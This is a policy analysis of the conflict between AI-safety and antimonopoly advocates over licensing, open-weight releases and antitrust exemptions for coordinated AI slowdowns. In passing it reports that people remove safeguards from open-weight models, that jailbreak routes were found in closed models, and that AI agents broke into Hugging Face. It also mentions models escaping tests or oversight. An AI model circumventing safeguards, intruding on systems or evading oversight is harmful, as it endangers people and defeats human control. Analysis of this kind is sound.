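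The Federal Aviation Administration must also certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. But the quality of certification depends on the people doing it. The agency left much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that company scientists would "run circles" around an agency without enough money or expertise.

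AI models are also harder to assess than drugs. A drug has a stated use and dose, while the same model can write a joke or a fraudulent election notice. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cope with such variety. Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but rarely that it has none. But Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that managing risk could not be optional when nobody could predict a model's future skills. An agency could still usefully test for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

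### The 2023 framework and the letter supporting it

Later in 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for an AI law, whose first proposal was licensing. According to Blumenthal's office, companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get one, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

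The framework also included provisions meant to address Hawley's complaint about captured agencies. The licensing body's staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the law. Hawley had accepted a licensing agency, but the framework kept his preferred remedy of letting victims sue.

The two senators did not say whether a company would need a single licence or a new one for each model, or whether it would have to wait for approval before training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that lawmakers would have to define what they were licensing. The Center for AI Policy wanted the bill to list specific criteria for high-risk systems, which the oversight body could adjust as it learned more.

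On 25 October 2023, two safety groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, endorsed licensing in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which called for a tiered federal system with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The government would block an advanced system's release unless its developer could show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Read literally, this standard might keep every general-purpose model off the market, because no company can show that its model treats people fairly in every possible use.

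The letter proposes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as the model for the new agency. This is a surprising choice, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly steps in afterwards, for example by ordering a recall. An AI regulator designed that way would not issue licences. The groups addressed the letter to eight lawmakers, including Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act.

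### How a licence could protect incumbents

The antimonopoly objection starts from the claim that much of the cost of a licence is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies. Suppose that a licence costs any developer $20 million a year in testing, security and legal work, and that every customer pays $100 a year for access to a model. (These numbers are invented.)

| Developer | Annual revenue | Customers | Cost of the licence | Cost if companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt |
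|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 100 million | 0.2% of revenue, or $0.20 per customer | The same |
| Medium | $500 million | 5 million | 4% of revenue, or $4 per customer | The same |
| Small | $40 million | 400,000 | 50% of revenue, or $50 per customer | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the small developer would have to raise its price by half to cover the licence, while the large one could add 20 cents. Delay would widen the gap. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would spend $30 million during a six-month review with nothing new to sell, but a large developer could keep earning money from its existing models.

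The exemption solves the problem for small developers but creates one for companies near the limit. A developer whose revenue rose by $1 million, from $499 million to $500 million, would owe $20 million. It might instead stop growing or sell itself to a larger company. Congress could avoid this by phasing in the cost or by paying for the tests itself, as S. 2938 would.

Exempting companies by revenue would also leave the same gap in safety coverage as SB 53 does. Altman's preferred test, based on what the model can do, would close the gap but make some start-ups pay for a licence. How much the fee matters to them depends on the cost of training. A $20 million licence adds 4% to the cost of a frontier model that takes $500 million to train, and investors who can fund the training can probably fund the licence too. If better methods cut the cost of training to $50 million, the same licence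 would add 40%.

Antimonopoly advocates also expect large companies to influence the agency that grants the licences. The agency would need experts, and most of them work or have worked for the companies it would regulate. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to recommend other people. The offer was not improper, but it shows how easily a leading company could help choose its own regulators.

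On this argument, licensing leads to fewer new competitors. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The thing about AI I am worried about*, called a licence "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". He added that antitrust law could not remove the barrier because the government would have created it. A successful start-up would have to go through the licensing process or sell itself to a licensed company, and many would find selling easier.

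Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how many companies would have reached the frontier without a licensing law. The need for chips and computing power already keeps most companies out. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few companies would be able to make the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer developers to watch. Marcus was more worried that a few companies would come to shape what everyone believes.

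A safety advocate could therefore accept the whole antimonopoly argument and still want licences, believing that five closely supervised developers are safer than fifty. Better exemptions and conflict-of-interest rules cannot settle that disagreement, because an antimonopoly advocate would see losing the other 45 developers as a serious harm.

### What happened in other industries

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, once oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that licensing had enriched incumbents by creating near-monopolies. Broadcast licences originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of these expectations, and companies used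 the wealth from their licences to gain political power.

This is one experienced regulator's judgement, and it does not compare similar markets with and without licences. The airwaves are also a special case because two stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so the government has to exclude someone. It has no such reason to limit the number of AI models, and Wheeler himself noted that they are not scarce in the way airwaves are.

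The commission also sets standards for devices that emit radio signals, and these work differently. Wheeler's favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the commission's criteria. Approving one company's toy does not prevent the commission from approving another's. A release licence for AI would be less likely to entrench incumbents if the law similarly required officials to approve every model that passed published tests.

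The history of American airlines supports this distinction. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board let no new company join the major national airlines. Congress then ended the board's control over who could fly where but kept safety certification, and new airlines soon entered the market. The economic licence had evidently protected incumbents far more than the safety rules had, though mergers later left a few airlines with most of the domestic market.

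The drug industry offers some support for Gans's prediction about start-ups. Small biotechnology companies often discover a drug and then sell it, or the whole company, to a larger firm before the most expensive trials, partly because of the cost of getting approval. Another reason is that large drug companies have factories and sales staff, which an AI start-up selling over the internet needs much less.

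None of these industries is a close match for AI. An airline builds its safety record over decades on much the same aircraft, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. A slow licensing agency could therefore hurt a new AI company more than a new airline. But a requirement limited to the most capable models would affect only a handful of developers.

### Licences for companies that are already dominant

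Several antimonopoly groups have supported a different kind of licence. In July 2023, Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in Congress to create a commission that would regulate online platforms. The commission would have to grant a licence to the operator of every dominant platform, unless the owner was foreign and national security officials rejected it. Companies would need the licence only after becoming dominant, so the requirement could not keep small competitors out.

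Dominant companies would face rules against favouring their own products and owning businesses that compete with their customers. Their top executives would certify each year that the company was complying, and could go to prison for up to five years for knowingly lying. If a company engaged in repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct and did nothing to address the causes, the commission could revoke its licence, and the company could no longer operate in the United States.

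In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Anna Lenhart (2023) thought that the bill's broad definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, and that the bill might force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses. Smaller companies would not need a licence, but for-profit ones would still have a duty to design their services to avoid harming people.

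*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project as endorsers of the bill. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, praised the requirement for dominant platforms to get a licence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project also applauded the bill. These groups do not oppose every licence, but they could still oppose one that controls who may enter a market.

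The Warren–Graham licence would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Revoking it could take almost two years, and longer if the company went to court. The licence would also miss a small company with a dangerous model. Lenhart notes that, for reasons like this, many supporters of licensing would rather base it on risk than on size, but that critics see risk-based approval as a barrier to new companies.

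Some antimonopoly scholars are more open to licensing. In a draft of their article on AI, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) listed "Entry Restrictions and Licensing Requirements" among the tools of utility law, along with structural separation and non-discrimination. Such restrictions make the most sense for a natural monopoly, where the government may accept a single supplier and control its prices and terms. According to TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania said in an interview that natural monopolies can sometimes be efficient, but that the decision whether to intervene must come early.

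Other antimonopoly advocates would rather prevent a monopoly than supervise it, because a company with an official licence and a protected market is hard to dislodge. A December 2023 letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023) suggested exploring structural separation, non-discrimination and public options for AI, and did not list licences. The Open Markets Institute did not ask for licences for model developers in its 2025 proposals to the White House either.

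### Where the camps stand in 2026

Most of the leading federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 would let officials stop a model in some circumstances without requiring every developer to get permission first. The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because a licensing law then keeps the model off the market, while a law that relies on stop orders lets the company release it. An understaffed agency would therefore hold up every developer under a licensing law and let dangerous models through under a stop-order law.

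| Proposal | Must a developer get approval before release? | When could officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No, but it must take part in federal testing | When the developer refuses to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No | When the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear | When they judge certain advanced models unsafe |
| Sanders's data centre bill | Yes, under further laws that Congress would have to pass before construction could resume | Depends on those laws |

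Press coverage has sometimes made these proposals sound more like licensing than they are. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that S. 2938 would keep a model from consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill only requires developers to cooperate with the tests. The Senate draft might come closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, and that negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

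The two safety groups that asked for licensing in 2023 have since pursued different policies. Encode put much of its effort into state disclosure laws, which have a better record of passing. The Future of Life Institute moved towards a ban. Its September 2025 statement, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting before release, which is much closer to what Altman proposed in 2023.

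Stop orders should worry antimonopoly advocates less than licences do. A start-up would not have to wait for approval or pay for a licence, so the arguments about fixed costs and entry mostly no longer apply. The risk of favouritism remains. The supporters that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors publicised included no specialist antimonopoly organisation.

Both camps could conceivably accept a licence that applied only to the most capable models and required officials to approve any model that passed published tests. The government would also pay for small companies' tests, and dominant developers would have to serve customers on equal terms. None of the proposals in the table combines these features. Amy Klobuchar may be the senator best placed to suggest them, since she has written a major antitrust bill and is the senior Democrat negotiating the Senate draft. So far, her stated condition for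 a deal concerns only safety. She wants developers to be required to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

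## The split over open-weight models

Officials can revoke a licence or order a company to stop selling a model, but neither step has much effect once the company has published the model's weights, because thousands of people may already have copies. Safety advocates therefore consider open release unusually risky, while many antimonopoly advocates see it as one of the few checks on the largest AI companies.

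### What release gives away

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and share the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers do not release the training data and code. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

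A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Even if the developer repairs the model, it cannot make anyone install the new version. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards, and once one skilled group has done so, everyone else can download the altered copy. Even people with harmless aims can weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model.

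The largest open models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the misuse risk at the frontier to come from well-resourced groups. This hardware barrier does not last long. Models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The competition case for openness

On 10 July 2024, staff in the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology published the statement "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". Two weeks later, the commission's chair, Lina Khan, a leading antimonopoly scholar, told start-up founders that open weights could promote competition and choice and make it cheaper to enter the market (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*). They could also free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", according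 to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). The staff statement set no rules, and the commission has had new leadership since 2025, so it is evidence of antimonopoly officials' views in 2024 rather than of current policy.

Suppose a start-up builds a legal assistant on a closed model. The model's developer could raise the price, withdraw the version that works best or launch its own legal assistant. If the start-up had instead downloaded an open model's weights, it could keep using the model without anyone's permission and switch cloud providers if one overcharged.

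Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Anyone with enough hardware can offer V4-Pro, which limits what any one seller can charge. Openness is only part of the explanation, though, since DeepSeek may also run its models more efficiently or accept lower profits.

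Independence from a supplier can matter in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, also supported open weights that July, while recommending that the government monitor powerful models for risks (NTIA (2024)). But it doubted that open weights would much change who builds the most advanced models, because computing power would remain scarce (NTIA). On that view, open weights mostly help companies that build applications, and that layer of the industry is already the most competitive.

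### When a giant gives its model away

Some of the strongest doubts about openness come from critics of corporate power. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, Whittaker and the AI Now Institute's West found that companies use "open" loosely, often as marketing, and that even a very open model leaves the computing power, data and labour needed to build a rival in the hands of a few firms. The three developed the argument in a later *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

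A dominant company can gain from releasing its model's weights. If outside programmers build tools around the free model, their improvements will fit the company's products, and it can use many of them without paying. Giving away a model also makes it harder for a smaller developer to charge for a similar one. Once competitors have left the market, the company can keep its next model closed.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing benefit from any popular open model, because its users need computing power to run it. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 other technology companies in urging American policymakers not to restrict open models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, called for more competition. In Microsoft's copy (2026), the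 signers contrasted open weights with an approach that "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

Nvidia and Microsoft are among the few providers of AI chips and cloud computing. Their interest explains why an antimonopoly group might want both open models and rules that make cloud companies treat customers equally, though it does not make the argument wrong. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, made a similar appeal in December and emphasised lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

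### The safety case and marginal risk

Safety advocates can point to harm that has already happened. Altered open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by experts from many countries. They worry more that an open model will one day help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

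In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google. The Next Web points out that xAI and Google, unlike developers of open-weight models, can repair their models after release.

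A user who gets a dangerous answer from an open model might have found the same help elsewhere, so the answer alone does not justify restrictions. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The estimate of how much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a made-up example, a criminal's chance of carrying out some attack is 2% with a search engine, 5% with the best existing open model and 6% with a new one. The developer can say that its release adds one percentage point, while a safety advocate can say that open models have added four. If ten developers each added one point, the chance would rise from 5% to 15% without any single release looking alarming. The 2026 report also warns that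 small increases can add up.

The test also favours whoever releases second. If a competitor has already published a model that gives the criminal a 6% chance, releasing an equally capable one adds almost nothing to that chance. This is a reasonable defence for the second developer, but a law that relied on it would do little once the first model was out.

There are few good measurements of how much risk open-weight models add. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions for harmful biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker might make them. It found that these versions remained weaker than its closed o3 model and added at most slightly to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies only to models of that generation. Tse and colleagues criticize most evaluations for still making no systematic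 comparison with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the size of the added risk as unsettled.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers have better evidence on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI (2026)). Most other estimates of the lag are shorter.

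| Estimate | Abilities tested | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so its tests showed open models catching up.

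An open model that trails the best closed models by only a few months can still be much less dangerous. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. British and American officials later tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it significantly weaker than the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In 41 tests on part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

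AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and hospitals and banks may need all of that time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### The 2023 letter to Meta

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addressed both sides of the argument in a June 2023 letter to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had offered its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, but within days the full model was available on a public file-sharing network. In the letter, published by Sen. Hawley's office (2023), the senators asked what risks Meta had assessed before the release and whether it had any policy on when to withhold a model from the public.

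The senators accepted much of the antimonopoly case. They wrote that centralised AI could "further entrench incumbent tech firms" and that open models could help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they thought companies could control closed models better, at least for now. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

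The senators' evidence of actual harm from LLaMA was thin, and included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" meant to intimidate, and said that companies with closed models were happy to see open competitors disappear (R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*). The letter did not deter Meta, which released Llama 2 for anyone to download six weeks later.

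### SB 1047 and modified copies

Open-source advocates feared that the shutdown clause in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would end open release, because developers cannot shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear. The bill's final text largely addressed this objection by applying the shutdown requirement only to models and modified copies that the developer still controlled.

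The rules on derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of a model, were a more serious obstacle. The developer's duty of reasonable care extended to every derivative. If a stranger removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and used it in an attack, the attorney general could argue that the developer should have expected this. Responsibility passed to the person who modified the model only if they spent over $10 million on computing power to modify it.

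A company that kept its weights private faced less of this risk, so the bill gave developers a reason not to release theirs. Safety advocates could answer that only the original developer could prevent the harm before release. The bill also included a limited test of marginal risk by excluding from its definition of critical harm any harm from information that an ordinary person could readily get without a model covered by the bill.

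TechFreedom (2024), a think tank sceptical of regulation, told the Federal Trade Commission that SB 1047 would create an agency to "license open-weight AI models". This was wrong because developers would not have needed permission to release anything, but TechFreedom was right that the bill could penalise developers whose models other people misused. Antimonopoly advocates were divided over this trade-off. In the summer of 2024, Khan was promoting open weights while Economic Security California Action was sponsoring SB 1047.

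### How later bills treat open release

SB 53 contains neither of SB 1047's disputed clauses. It requires the same report from a developer that publishes weights as from one that sells access, which makes the law easier for supporters of openness to accept. It also does not stop a developer from openly releasing a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

The June 2026 federal draft, written in the U.S. House of Representatives, was more specific. It listed releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, according to the timing FPF describes, a company that already sold access to a model would have had to publish a new report by the day it released the weights. The draft's $50 million revenue threshold would have exempted most start-ups that adapt open models.

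The draft's definition of weapons risk counted only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that a downloadable Chinese model had already made the same assistance public. California's SB 53 makes this argument harder because it excludes only information available to the public in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model.

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would be useful for an open model only before its release. A report published on release day would come too late, so officials would need earlier warning from an assessor, an employee or the developer. The White House's voluntary reviews leave out open models, according to The Next Web.

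### Chinese models and both camps

Chinese laboratories have become the usual source of open models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The best of these models are now serious commercial rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

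Antimonopoly advocates see Chinese open-weight models as evidence that competitors can challenge the American leaders. The models also make American limits on open weights look more harmful, since such limits could leave a small business to choose between a closed American model and an open Chinese one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill could help new American developers, but it could equally become a subsidy for Meta or Nvidia.

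A purely American restriction would not remove Chinese models from the internet, which is a problem for safety advocates. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points, but that developers lose control once they publish weights. American limits would matter most for models more capable than anything China has released. If OpenAI published the weights of its strongest model, people everywhere would gain abilities that no open model yet offers.

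### Possible compromises

**Delayed release** would give defenders time to fix weaknesses before everyone has the model. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.AI says it let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then sold access, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that Chinese developers might accept some restraint. A delay harms competition less than a ban, though the developer would decide who gets early access and could favour its business partners. The LLaMA leak also shows that a release to selected users may not stay limited for long.

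Testing before release is also possible. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes tested it in between. Eleven days is short, and testers learn little about what an attacker could do with a model if they only test it with its safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues want developers to test altered versions as well and judge the model by the worst result. Government testers could do this for small developers for free.

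**Duties above a capability level** would not affect most open models. Tse and colleagues propose intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well behind. Start-ups that adapt older models would face few requirements. But the frontier moves, and a model far behind the leaders in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model of 2026. Basing duties on a fixed list of dangerous abilities would therefore protect the public better than basing them on a model's rank.

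Antimonopoly advocates could object that such duties would begin just as an open model became good enough to threaten OpenAI or Google. Tse and colleagues would also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add protections to an open model after release. This is sound as a safety rule, but it would let a company sell abilities in a closed model that a competitor could not release in an open one.

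Developers might avoid some of this conflict by removing hazardous material from the training data, since a model cannot easily acquire that knowledge later. Tse and colleagues consider this among the most durable defences, although a user could still supply the missing information. Filtering the data needs no official gatekeeper, so an antimonopoly group would have little reason to oppose it.

Any rule that lets officials block publication may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. One such protection would be a short deadline for officials to decide. If officials missed it, antimonopoly advocates would probably want the release to go ahead, so that an agency could not protect incumbents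 by doing nothing. Safety advocates would probably want the release to wait, because a developer would lose only some months of business from a mistaken delay, while a mistaken release could not be undone.

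## The split over antitrust exemptions for AI safety

If one developer delays a risky model, its customers can switch to a rival that hasn't delayed. Delays work better when rivals make them together, but competitors who agree to limit what they sell usually break antitrust law. In 2026 AI companies began asking for an antitrust exemption, a law or official waiver that lets competitors make agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law. Many antimonopoly advocates saw the request as cover for a cartel. Safety advocates were divided because many wanted a slowdown but did not trust the companies to run it.

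### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that slow down because they promised each other they would may well violate it, but a company that slows down on its own does not, even if a rival then does the same.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend such agreements by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show first that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

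Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If an illegal agreement cost 20 million subscribers $2 each, the companies would owe $120 million rather than $40 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from competing on price because cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges might be more generous to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

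### Three agreements among rivals

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to tell one another whenever a model escaped its test environment, the agreement would not limit what any of them could sell, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would probably approve. The companies would need to leave prices, costs and release dates out of their reports, because rivals can use these details to coordinate. According to Felstead, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include all three companies, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025.

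If AI developers adopt a common test of whether a model can help a novice make a virus, courts would usually apply the rule of reason to that too, because a shared test helps customers compare products. But incumbents could design the test to exclude a newcomer. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic pipe out of a model building code. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against one of the steel companies in 1988. AI developers could reduce this risk by letting an independent body write the test and leaving each company free to decide what to do about a bad result.

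A joint pause in training is much riskier. If the three companies promise one another to stop training larger models for six months, they are agreeing to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn outright. Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work and notifies its rivals, who then pause similar models until someone finds a fix. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

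Promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

A court might still apply the rule of reason to a pause. The Supreme Court applied it in 1984 to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but struck the limit down anyway. AI developers would struggle to argue that their products also depend on an agreement, since they already sell models without one.

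OpenAI's charter has for years included a promise of this kind. If a safety-minded rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement but could hardly help the rival without it.

### Anthropic's suggestion and the Schiff–Banks amendment

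The 2026 dispute began with an essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, on AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead replied on 29 June that even if the companies could verify each other's compliance, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a deal.

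Two weeks later, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have permitted one. The amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) lists the risks that companies could cooperate to reduce, including AI that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human oversight or dangerously improves itself. It also lists theft of AI by a hostile country such as China.

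The amendment contains two exemptions. The first would let companies share information and assistance related to these risks. The second would let them coordinate to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, provided they first tell the attorney general in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.

If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the cooperation served any other purpose. Companies receiving information would need internal controls to keep it from reaching, say, their sales staff. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a sham arrangement.

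These protections are real, but the amendment also had gaps that would trouble an antimonopoly advocate. It required companies to notify the attorney general but not to get permission, so a pause could begin the same day. It also required the government to keep the notices secret, and it set no expiry date for the exemptions. The exemptions would have applied to state antitrust laws similar to the federal ones, because the amendment borrowed its definition of antitrust law from a 2015 cybersecurity statute that includes them. State attorneys general could have lost some of their power to challenge a collusive pause as a result.

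A less obvious gap concerns boycotts. The amendment expressly rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts in the exemption for sharing information, but not in the exemption for agreements to limit dangerous AI. Suppose Google and two other developers agree to pause training, and Google also agrees not to rent chips to a fourth developer that continues. They could argue that the second exemption covers this because cutting off the fourth developer limits dangerous AI. A court might disagree, but Congress could prevent the argument by extending the ban on boycotts to both exemptions.

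The attorney general would also have wide discretion, since companies would lose their immunity if he or she decided they were acting in bad faith. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of four carmakers that had agreed with California to exceed the emissions standards Trump wanted, then dropped it months later. An attorney general could similarly threaten a pause the president disliked, or ignore a cartel run by the president's donors, so both camps have reason to want a second enforcer.

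Schiff and Banks filed the amendment, but the Senate did not vote on it at the time. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. The exemption had not become law when the argument became public in September.

### Amodei's request and Altman's reply

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He wanted companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities without halting training. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. He acknowledged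 that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Amodei asked for only a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

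The Trump administration's first public reaction was hostile. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep out challengers while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). An antimonopoly group could have made the same argument. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

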